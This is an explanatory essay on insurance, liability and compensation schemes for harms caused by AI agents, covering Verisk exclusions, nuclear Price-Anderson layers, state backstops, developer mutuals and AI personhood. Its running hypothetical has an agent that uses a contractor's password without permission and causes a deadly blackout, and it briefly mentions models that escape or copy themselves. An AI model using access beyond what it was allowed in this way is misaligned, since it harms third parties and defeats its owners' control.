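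Insurers also have little evidence about how often AI systems cause blackouts or other serious physical harm. RAND examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. Hinton reports that 84 per cent of the incidents involved misinformation and deepfakes, and that 60 per cent of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that companies that deploy AI barely appear in the data.

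The number of claims is also changing quickly. American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to a Gallagher Re study described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Testudo, which sells AI insurance, was one of Gallagher Re's partners in the study. By the time an insurer has several years of claims for one model, its customers will probably have replaced that model.

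The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. This is little more than a guess because there is so little data, and AIUC benefits if customers take the danger seriously. But the insurance industry as a whole could absorb a loss of that size. Natural disasters cost insurers about $137 billion in 2024, by the reinsurer Swiss Re's estimate. Insurers could pay because they had charged premiums for those risks for decades and had spread them widely, whereas most have not yet charged anything for AI risks.

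### Exclusions, explicit cover and silence

In January 2026, Verisk introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a company's activities injure people or damage property. Verisk's ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of the exclusion forms, and the right-hand column below applies them to the blackout.

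| Form | Cover it removes | Effect after the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation | The refrigeration firm would have no cover for the man's death or for spoiled food |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The firm's cover for the death and the food would remain |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products sold or work completed | The company that sold the agent could lose its cover |

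These effects depend on the agent counting as generative AI. AI Central thinks the definition in CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 is broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. But Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Verisk is considering further exclusions for agents, so the existing forms may not exclude everything agents do. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much wider exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

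It is unclear how many insurers use the Verisk exclusions. Hinton reports that ISO's forms appear in more than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies, but that RAND has no data on the adoption of these exclusions. AIG and Chubb have the option to use them. AIG says that it adopts ISO's forms automatically, but it told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to implement AI exclusions. Artzt and deVadoss claim in *Agentic AI and the law* that most large insurers have adopted Verisk's wording or something broader. Most may have the option to use such wording, but there is little evidence that most have put an exclusion into their customers' policies.

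Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. Marsh has an interest in the outcome because it earns money by arranging cover. But it has enough clients for insurers to take the threat seriously.

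Allen (2026) is also worried, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he proposes four policies to build an insurance market that would speed up AI adoption. But slower adoption isn't always bad. If no insurer will cover an agent at a price its owner can afford, perhaps the owner shouldn't run it, but this follows only if insurers refuse because they know the risk is high. At present, they may refuse because they can't measure it.

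Some insurers do sell explicit AI cover. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Its HSB division sells small and medium businesses a policy that covers injuries from physical systems under AI control, with examples including a slippery floor caused by an AI-managed heating and cooling system. If the refrigeration firm had bought $50 million of cover, the policy and the firm's own assets would pay $70 million of the $300 million, or about 23 per cent. A company can combine policies from several insurers for a higher total, but each insurer must be willing to accept the risk.

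Most insurance policies don't mention AI. Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policies neither expressly include nor exclude it. RAND points out that this silence leaves cover possible but makes a dispute more likely.

These disputes can last for years. In 2017 malware called NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war, and Western governments had blamed the attack on the Russian military. An American appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. A refrigeration firm with $20 million and the family of a dead man probably could not wait six years for the money, as Merck did.

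### How much cover do the AI companies have?

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to Financial Times reporting that Insurance Journal (2025) summarises. One person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors. OpenAI may have bought more cover since then.

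The same reporting did not include a figure for Anthropic's insurance cover, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* says the company was using its own resources to help pay its copyright settlement.

A $300 million policy would cover the blackout but only 0.06 per cent of a $500 billion disaster. George Lewin-Smith, the head of Testudo, says the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in selling more cover, but Kalinich and Studer also say the industry has too little capacity.

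OpenAI has considered setting up a "captive", an insurance company that it would own. A captive holds its owner's money, so it doesn't transfer the risk to anyone else. It could still help victims if the law kept that money away from the owner's lenders and suppliers in a bankruptcy.

### What would existing policies pay for an autonomous act?

Suppose the refrigeration firm and the electricity company each have the usual policies, none of which mentions AI. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, suggests that the electricity company, as the victim of the intrusion, would find it easier to claim. Its cyber policy would probably pay to investigate and repair the damage, because such policies usually cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible. The refrigeration firm's cyber policy would not automatically pay for an attack on somebody else.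 It might pay if it covered "system failure" and the agent's behaviour met the policy's definition of that term.

The firm might also have errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's professional work. Cover generally requires an allegation that the company committed a wrongful act. Stewarts think a claimant would have to argue that the firm failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to an agent going rogue, not just show that the agent had done so.

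If legislators adopted strict liability, a careful firm could owe damages without having done anything wrong, and its errors-and-omissions insurer might refuse to pay because of that requirement. General liability insurance would fit better, since it normally covers accidental injury and property damage whether or not the company was careless. But Verisk's exclusions apply to this type of insurance.

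Many policies exclude harm that the insured company "expected or intended". The agent chose to use the contractor's password, but nobody at the firm wanted it to. Stewarts recommend that policyholders start from the position that only humans can intend harm. National Law Review likewise says that the ordinary rules for interpreting policies tend to favour the policyholder, though its advice is for policyholders.

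Gervais and Nay propose attributing an AI system's conduct to the company behind it. If a court treated the intrusion as the firm's intentional act on that basis, the electricity company might win its lawsuit, but the firm's insurer could then argue that the policy excluded the claim. If the insurer succeeded, the electricity company would have a judgment against a firm that had only $20 million. A legislature could prevent this by specifying that the attribution applies to liability and not to insurance.

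The dead man's family would face a similar problem. Evidence that the firm was careless would help them, but if it was too strong, it could also put the insurance payout at risk. If an engineer had warned of a simultaneous restart and her manager had told her to forget it, the insurer could argue that the firm had expected the harm.

Directors' and officers' insurance protects executives from claims that they managed the company badly. It might pay out if shareholders sued the firm's directors for failing to supervise the agent, but the money would normally go to the shareholders or the company, not to the victims of the blackout. David Sacks has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances deny directors cover by using a safety report their company had made internally under a voluntary industry agreement. This would give executives a reason to act on such reports, but it might also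 give them a reason to discourage employees from writing them.

Even when a policy clearly applies, the payment may depend on how many events the losses count as. Suppose an agent breaks into 100 companies and does $900,000 of damage to each, and its owner's policy has a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit for each event. The insurer pays $10 million if the break-ins count as one event, but nothing if they count as 100, because each loss is below the deductible. If the damage were $3 million per company, the insurer would pay $200 million for 100 events, unless the policy also limited the total for the year. Stewarts warn that thousands of actions by agents could raise the same question.

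### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance may also prevent accidents. In the nineteenth century, steam boilers often exploded, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. The company, now called HSB, sells the AI policy for small and medium businesses.

LawAI, a legal research institute, has published an argument that insurers act as private regulators because safety is profitable for them. Lower risks let an insurer charge less and attract more customers, and once it has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. The author disclosed a job at AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and AIUC's founders make a similar case in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They have an obvious reason to argue this, but their motives don't affect whether insurers profit from preventing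 accidents.

The refrigeration firm won't buy the $50,000 device that staggers the restarts, because the device would save it only $18,000 a year. But an insurer that covered the whole $300 million loss would save $270,000 a year, so it could offer the firm a large discount for installing the device or refuse to insure the firm without it. Insurance could therefore restore the incentive that the firm lacks because it is judgment-proof.

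An insurer also sees the records of many customers, so it could compare their near misses and warn all of them after the first accident.

All of this depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the firm has installed the device. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the firm will save nothing by installing it. The firm may even become less careful than it was without insurance, because it no longer fears losing its $20 million. Economists call this moral hazard. A deductible only reduces the problem. With a $5 million deductible, the device would save the firm only $4,500 a year.

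The behaviour of an AI agent is much harder to check than a device on a compressor. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to investigate one incident at OpenAI. An insurer that collected $60,000 a year from the refrigeration firm could not afford a similar investigation. It could instead require simple precautions, such as a limit on how many compressors may start in a minute, or test a popular model once on behalf of all the customers that use it. Insurers already base many AI policies on simulations of how often a system makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit.

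Cyber insurance is the usual precedent for AI insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* points out that applicants must answer long questionnaires about their security and pay less if they have good safeguards. But the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had not yet lived up to hopes that it would improve companies' security. Insurers lacked good data on which safeguards worked, and they were competing for customers who could choose a less demanding insurer. AI insurers face the same problems and have even less data.

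Insurers can regulate only the risks they know they are covering. An insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to inspect it, and if a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may not have thought about it. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* argues that even a refusal to insure encourages safety, because AI companies will develop clearer standards to get cover. This is plausible for a small company whose customers insist on insurance, but the largest developers have raised tens of billions of dollars without much insurance.

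The policy limit restricts what an insurer will do to prevent a loss, as well as what it will pay. With a $50 million limit, the device would save the insurer $45,000 a year and the firm another $18,000, because a $300 million blackout would still bankrupt the firm. The combined saving of $63,000 is more than the device costs, so the policy could lead the firm to install it even though the insurer would pay only a sixth of the claims.

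By the same calculation, halving a 1 per cent annual risk of the $500 billion disaster would save an insurer with a policy limit of $300 million only $1.5 million a year. The safety programme costs $1 billion. The insurer might insist on cheap precautions, but it would have no financial reason to demand the programme or to ask its customer to delay a dangerous model.

An insurer can also be judgment-proof. If it has $200 million and covers 1,000 firms that use the same model, a fault in the model will bankrupt it whether the claims total $1 billion or $10 billion. It therefore has no more to gain from preventing the larger disaster than the smaller one.

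## Who could pay beyond the owner?

After the blackout, the refrigeration firm's $20 million and a $50 million insurance policy would leave $230 million of claims unpaid. Other companies in the industry could contribute to the rest, or the state could pay it. Some writers have suggested a third source, the AI system itself. The United States already combines industry and state funding for accidents at nuclear power stations, and several proposals for AI borrow from that scheme.

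### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits their liability and ensures that some money is available for victims. At first, private insurers provided $60 million and the government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with contributions from the operators.

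The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts now available after an accident at one large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | How much | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million | After the accident, from premiums the operator has paid every year |
| Industry contributions | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total | After the accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year |
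| Surcharge | The same owners | Another 5 per cent, or about $0.75 billion in total | If the first two layers are not enough |
| Above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | Whatever Congress approves | After Congress votes |

The first layer is cheap: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. The second layer costs nothing until there is an accident, but the money could then take more than six years to collect because each reactor's yearly payment is capped. If payouts will exceed 15 per cent of the money in the scheme, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

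The act also makes claims easier to win. Reactor owners take on all liability for harm to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether a supplier was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, owners give up most of their legal defences.

The largest payout followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. In all, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The scheme has therefore dealt well with a modest accident, but no American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners of 95 reactors would pay for a disaster at another owner's reactor.

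A disaster could also exceed the cap. The Congressional Research Service notes that damage to the public from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion. The cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion, and the act doesn't specify where Congress should get the rest of the money.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $100 billion. Damage above the cap then averages about $840,000 a year, not much less than the operator's premium, and victims or taxpayers bear it. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation, whereas ordinary lawsuits might take longer to compensate them or never do so.

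In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, also replies that a company can't pay more than its assets anyway, so victims are better off with a legal cap well above those assets and compulsory insurance. If an operator has $5 billion in assets, victims could collect up to $5 billion without the scheme and up to $16.3 billion with it.

This reply works for a small company but not for a very rich one. If Congress gave Alphabet the same $16.3 billion cap, the company would escape damages it could easily have paid, at its victims' expense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) observes that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

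### Why the operators inspect each other

An accident that used up the first two layers would cost about $15.5 billion. The insurer would pay 3 per cent of this, the owner of the failed reactor 1 per cent, and the owners of the other 94 reactors 96 per cent. The scheme therefore gives operators little reason to prevent accidents at their own reactors, although they have other reasons, such as the risk of losing an expensive reactor. But it gives them a strong reason to make sure that other operators are careful.

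After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts from each company to review the others. Shared liability was only part of their motive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), whose author sits on INPO's advisory board, they also realised that one bad company could destroy public confidence in all of them.

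INPO also has some power over its members. Regulators require each reactor site to carry $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up after an accident, and the only insurer that sells it is a mutual that the operators own. The mutual requires its members to belong to INPO, so an operator that left INPO could lose insurance it must have. In the late 1980s, regulators shut a Pennsylvania plant where control-room staff slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board and the regulator the warnings that the plant's managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

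AI companies would find this harder to copy. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so an inspector from another company did not work for a competitor. The Los Angeles Times article concedes that few AI companies will want to lend out key employees or risk revealing their secrets. It also argues that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear harsher government regulation, and that the American government may no longer be able to make that threat credible.

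### A capped scheme for AI developers

Trout proposes adapting the nuclear rules for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be the only company liable. It would be liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, and would have to buy insurance.

He thinks insurers would do more to prevent AI catastrophes than they usually do to prevent losses. An insurer that pays for safety research normally helps its competitors too, so it has little reason to fund any. But no single insurer could cover an AI catastrophe, so insurers would have to pool their money, as they did for nuclear power. The pool would have no competitors, so it would keep the benefit of its research. It could also advise developers frankly, since they could not take their business elsewhere.

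Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers run fewer systems rather than take more care with each one. For example, the $50 billion AI company bought only two of the five worthwhile $100 million precautions. If the company and its insurer together had to pay up to $200 billion, they would have reason to buy four. Raising the cap to $500 billion, the full cost of the disaster, would give them reason to add only the fifth.

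But running fewer systems may be the right response. A developer that expects to pay only $200 billion for a $500 billion disaster may run a system that does more harm than good on average, even after taking every sensible precaution. A low cap is therefore most harmful when the best precaution is not to run the system.

Making only the developer liable has the same drawback as the AI LEAD Act. If the blackout counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the refrigeration firm would owe nothing. Trout cites research finding that deployers can do less to prevent accidents as systems become more autonomous. That may be true of a model that escapes from its developer's computers, but this deployer could have prevented the blackout by limiting how many compressors started at once.

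The nuclear scheme also depends on having many members. It collects $15 billion from 95 reactors by charging each at most $158 million in its main layer. If there were five leading AI developers, the same contribution from each would raise $790 million. To raise $500 billion, each would have to contribute $100 billion.

### The state as insurer of last resort

A state can pay for a disaster that a small industry cannot, because it can borrow the money immediately and collect taxes for decades afterwards. A fund that has to save the money first may be too slow. A levy of 1 per cent of Anthropic's recent revenue would raise about $0.7 billion a year, so the fund would need nearly 150 years to save $100 billion.

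After the attacks of September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and the United States created a federal backstop. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and after a large attack the government pays 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above a deductible. It can later recover some or all of this through a surcharge on policies. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three layers of cover for the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure catastrophic losses.

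Some industry officials have also called for the US government to provide a backstop for AI liability, according to Hindustan Times. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that others in government and industry oppose shielding developers from liability, because they think the fear of lawsuits makes developers manage risks properly. A backstop pays victims what the developer cannot, while a shield takes away their claim against the developer. The nuclear scheme does both, but a legislature could provide a backstop and still let victims claim all of the developer's assets.

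The way the state charges for its promise to pay can affect how careful companies are. The American fund for people injured by vaccines gets its money from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. It has paid more than $5 billion without victims having to prove that a manufacturer was careless. But a manufacturer with excellent safety checks pays the same tax as one with poor checks, so the tax doesn't reward better checks. That may be acceptable for vaccines, which regulators test before anyone can sell them, but nobody tests AI models as thoroughly.

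Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes the same complaint about the government's old nuclear promise. Each plant's fee was its maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout wants AI developers to pay fees that reflect how dangerous their models are.

Under his scheme, developers whose models use more than a certain amount of computing power would pay a fee before each training run, and the government would promise to cover the damages if a disaster followed. The fee would depend on the size of the run, the harm that officials expect from various disasters, and the probability that experts assign to each.

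Suppose officials estimate that a disaster would cost $500 billion, and experts estimate that a particular training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing it. The fee would be $5 billion. A $1 billion safety programme that halved the risk would save the developer $2.5 billion in fees, so the developer would buy it, even if its own assets were only $50 billion. The state's promise would protect victims, and the fee would give the developer a reason to be careful again. But if the experts put the probability at 0.1 per cent when it was actually 1 per cent, the programme would save only $250 million in fees, and the developer would not buy it.

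The proposal therefore depends on the experts, some of whom would work for the developers. To get honest answers from them, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted. If respondents predict on average that 20 per cent will call a model dangerous, and 35 per cent do, those who called it dangerous get a bonus. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the model is dangerous will expect that opinion to be more common than other people realise, so she expects to earn most by reporting it.

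A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from the bonus. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Its answers would then affect only its competitors' fees, which it would like to raise. But developers would all benefit from agreeing to call every model safe. Trout would fine developers for such an agreement, reward whistleblowers, and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered the developers.

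The method rewards people for saying what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong. If every expert has overlooked the same danger, as everyone at the refrigeration firm overlooked the simultaneous restart, honest answers will produce a fee that is much too low. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

He would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that adds more public money when several developers support a project. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds them together and squares the total. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the formula yields $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, it yields $16 million, so the government adds $12 million. The formula favours research that many companies find useful, but it would also reward developers for pretending to support each other's projects.

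Unlike every other arrangement here, the fee could discourage developers from risking human extinction, because they would pay it beforehand. A government could not compensate anyone after extinction, and Trout calls governments judgment-proof against that risk too. In that case, the fee would be a tax on dangerous training runs rather than insurance.

### Making rivals pay

Under shared residual liability, rivals would pay what the responsible company could not. Friedman models this on the insurance guaranty associations in every American state. When an insurer goes bankrupt, the association pays the claims of the insurer's customers, up to a limit, and collects the money from the surviving insurers.

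Suppose the AI company with $50 billion in assets has three rivals. If it caused the $500 billion disaster, each rival would owe $150 billion of the damages the company couldn't cover. The $1 billion safety programme would still save the company only $250 million a year, but it would save each rival $750 million. None of the four would pay for the programme alone, but any two rivals would gain by paying for it together, and all four could do so at a modest cost to each.

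The companies would therefore need to cooperate, and Friedman expects them to. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or share software that detects dangerous behaviour. No company can easily profit from selling such software because others can copy it, but under shared liability a company benefits when its rivals use it. He suggests exempting these agreements from antitrust rules, which normally prevent deals between competitors.

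A company may be less careful if its rivals pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay nothing until the company had spent all it had, so it would have as much to lose as it does now. He also considers intervening earlier, in case a failing company is about to make an important safety discovery or might sell its technology to somebody worse. The rivals' payments could then be loans. This seems risky, because any AI company in trouble could claim that the world needed its research.

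The economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997) that insurers took more risk with their investments after American states set up guaranty associations. This suggests that their rivals were not watching them closely enough to prevent it. One reason may be that customers no longer needed to choose a safe insurer. That reason would matter less for AI, because the man who died in the blackout never chose the refrigeration firm. A handful of AI companies could also watch each other more easily than hundreds of insurers can. But the study does show that making companies share the cost of a harm doesn't guarantee that any of them will prevent it.

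Friedman would divide the bill according to each company's risk, which he suggests estimating from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Trout's criticism of the old nuclear fees applies here too, because a company could reduce its share by being smaller but not by testing its models better. Rewarding better testing would require someone to inspect the tests.

The rivals might also be unable to pay. If the disaster turned customers and governments against AI, all the companies would lose money just as each had to pay $150 billion. If one went bankrupt, the other two would owe $225 billion each and might fail too. A yearly limit on payments, like the one for nuclear operators, could prevent this, but victims would then have to wait for compensation.

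### A mutual insurer owned by developers

AI companies could also set money aside together before a disaster. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool their spending on safety research. They argue that ordinary lawsuits won't do this because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement written by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong.

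Mutuals have a long record. According to Transformer, Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, and it encouraged people to build in brick instead of wood. Today, shipowners' mutuals insure about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against third-party claims. If claims exceed premiums, these mutuals can demand more money from their members.

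An AI mutual would have an advantage over an ordinary insurer because its members understand the technology and would pay for bad decisions themselves. Unlike the captive that OpenAI has considered, it would hold more than one company's money. But it would still face correlated losses. If four developers each paid in $5 billion a year, they would have $100 billion after five years, enough for the direct damage that the insurance start-up AIUC expects from a catastrophe. They would need 25 years to save enough for the $500 billion disaster. Until then, the mutual would have to demand more money from its members after a disaster, which would put it in much the same position as Friedman's companies.

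Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC, and Trout discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he is a research fellow there. AIUC could benefit if the law required developers to buy cover. PYMNTS reports that some in the industry consider warnings about uninsured AI risks overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance. However, a mutual might take customers from AIUC, and Trout wrote favourably about mutuals in 2024, when he was still an independent researcher.

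### Would the companies watch each other or collude?

The four arrangements differ in when the money arrives and in who has a reason to prevent the harm.

| Arrangement | Who pays, and when | Reason for the owner to take care | Reason for other companies to watch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style layers | The owner's insurer, then all operators, after the accident | Weak in the second layer, where the owner pays the same as everyone else | Strong, because they pay most of the bill |
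| State indemnity with fees | Developers pay fees before training, and the state pays after a disaster | Strong if the fees reflect the real risk | Weak, except to report a rival as dangerous |
| Shared residual liability | Rivals, after the owner has spent all it has | The same as now, plus pressure from rivals | Strong if there are only a few rivals |
| Mutual insurer | All members, mostly before a disaster | Depends on how well premiums reflect the risk | Strong, and the mutual can inspect members or refuse to cover them |

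Companies that share a bill for damages can reduce it by preventing accidents or by preventing victims from winning in court. Under Friedman's proposal, the rivals owe nothing unless a court finds the first company liable, so they would have a reason to pay for its lawyers, keep embarrassing evidence to themselves and lobby for weaker liability rules. Friedman accepts that his scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found AI companies liable, but he doesn't consider that it might encourage the companies to keep such findings rare. Trout thinks insurers will lobby for stricter safety rules, but they could easily lobby for weaker liability rules too, since a safer industry and weaker liability would each save them money.

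Joint inspection can also become too friendly, because inspectors may go easy on a company that will soon inspect them. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the Fukushima accident, which found that the way the country governed nuclear power encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" even while they followed the formal procedures.

If insurance is compulsory, the largest developers could also use a mutual to keep out competitors. They might require tests that only a large company could afford, or refuse to insure anyone who publishes an open-source model. Some of these decisions would be reasonable, but outsiders would find it difficult to tell a sensible safety rule from an attempt to protect profits. Similarly, an agreement to delay a dangerous model looks much like an agreement to avoid competing. A legislature that exempted AI companies from antitrust rules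 would therefore need somebody other than the companies to approve their agreements.

Shared liability still seems better than leaving the loss with victims, because the companies' money would be available for compensation even if they never inspected each other. But the same bill gives the companies two motives, and a legislature that expected them to replace a regulator would be relying on the better one.

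### Could the AI system pay?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In the same resolution, the Parliament suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for makers and owners who contributed to the fund. The next year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

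The law already treats companies as persons although they have no minds, and a legislature could do the same for robots. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accept this in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), but argue that legislatures shouldn't, because people would use robots to shield themselves from liability. If an owner could say that the robot was responsible, victims would have to sue a machine that might have no money and that no court could meaningfully punish.

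They illustrate this with the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin. The council ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to banks and metal traders. When the creditors sued the member governments, the House of Lords held that the council was a separate legal person and that its members didn't owe its debts. Some of the world's richest governments therefore had no legal duty to pay, although the creditors later received a partial settlement.

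The refrigeration agent is an extreme case of Shavell's judgment-proof model because it has no assets and would pay nothing for a blackout of any size. If the law made the agent liable instead of the firm, the dead man's family and the other victims would lose the $20 million they could have collected from the firm. The firm would also save nothing by preventing the next blackout, because it would no longer pay for one.

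A legislature could require anyone who runs an agent like this one to hold $300 million in deposits or insurance to compensate victims. The refrigeration firm couldn't deposit that much, so it would have to buy the insurance it now has little reason to buy. Victims could then collect in full, and the insurer could reward the firm for taking precautions.

But these benefits come from the funding. The legislature could achieve the same result by requiring the firm to buy the insurance and keeping the agent as property. Personhood would add some convenience, because victims could sue one defendant without first working out which company in the supply chain was to blame, and the firm's lenders would have no claim on the agent's money. Arbel and colleagues propose an A-corp, a company that AIs run and humans own, which would have similar advantages.

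A law could let victims sue the agent without releasing its owner. Bryson and colleagues' objection is decisive against a law that does release the owner, particularly if the agent needs little funding. If the law required only $10 million in funding and released the firm, victims would get half of what they could collect now. The agent's liability would not shield anyone if victims could claim the $10 million and then sue the firm for the rest.

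### Agents without owners

Sometimes there may be no owner to release from liability, because the owner has died or is hiding behind shell companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, discusses liability mainly in such cases. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it likes. A society could therefore give an AI agent the duty to pay for harm, and an identity that victims can sue, without giving it a right to vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

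Maritime law has done something similar for centuries. If a ship damages a harbour and its owner is abroad or unknown, an American court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. In 1844, the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel* because its captain had attacked other vessels, even though its owners were innocent. This works because a ship is valuable and a court can have it held in port.

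It would be hard to collect damages from an AI agent itself. The agent may have copied itself to computers in several countries, and the copies may have no resale value. If it has earned money, the money may be in a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent can open. A fine could influence an agent that needs money for its goals, but an agent that can earn enough to pay for a catastrophe might be dangerous because of that ability.

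Courts have already dealt with a milder version of the problem. Ooki DAO was an organisation whose members governed a cryptocurrency trading system by voting online. It had no managers or registered office. When an American regulator sued it in 2022, a judge let the regulator deliver the lawsuit through the help chat on Ooki's website. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, and in 2023 the judge ordered it to pay a penalty of about $644,000 and close the website. The judge could treat Ooki as an association because it had members, even if they were hard to name, whereas an agent that had outlived its owner would have none.

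Personhood might help in such a case if the agent had registered and set money aside while its owner was alive. The law could require this, as it requires cars to have number plates and insurance. Cloud companies could refuse to run agents without a valid registration, and a court could order them to switch off an agent whose funding had expired. But the agents most likely to lack an owner, such as those criminals have released, are the least likely to have registered.

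Victims of those agents would need a fund that doesn't depend on finding anyone. In Britain, insurers set up such a fund for road accidents in 1946, the Motor Insurers' Bureau. It compensates people injured by drivers who are uninsured or can't be traced. Insurers pay for it and pass the cost on to insured drivers.

If a million registered agents each contributed $30 a year to a similar fund, it could pay for a $300 million blackout once every ten years. A $500 billion disaster would cost $500,000 per agent, so the state would have to pay for most of it. The fund would not make an ownerless agent more careful, but it could demand its money back from a cloud company that had hosted the agent without checking its registration. Cloud companies would then have a reason to check, though their checks would not catch an agent running on stolen computers.

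## Can owners be made to answer for the risk before a catastrophe happens?

The refrigeration firm would owe damages only after the blackout. A government could instead have limited in advance how many compressors the firm's agent could start per minute, and fined the firm for exceeding the limit even if nothing went wrong. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared these two ways of controlling risk. He thought the choice depended on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each method costs to run.

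### Liability or regulation?

Liability has an advantage when companies know more than officials, because it lets each company choose its own precautions. AI developers may not understand their models well, but they usually understand them better than a government department does. The refrigeration firm also knows more about its compressors than an inspector would.

Regulation has an advantage over liability for catastrophes because an inspector can act even if the company could never pay for the damage and even if no victim could sue.

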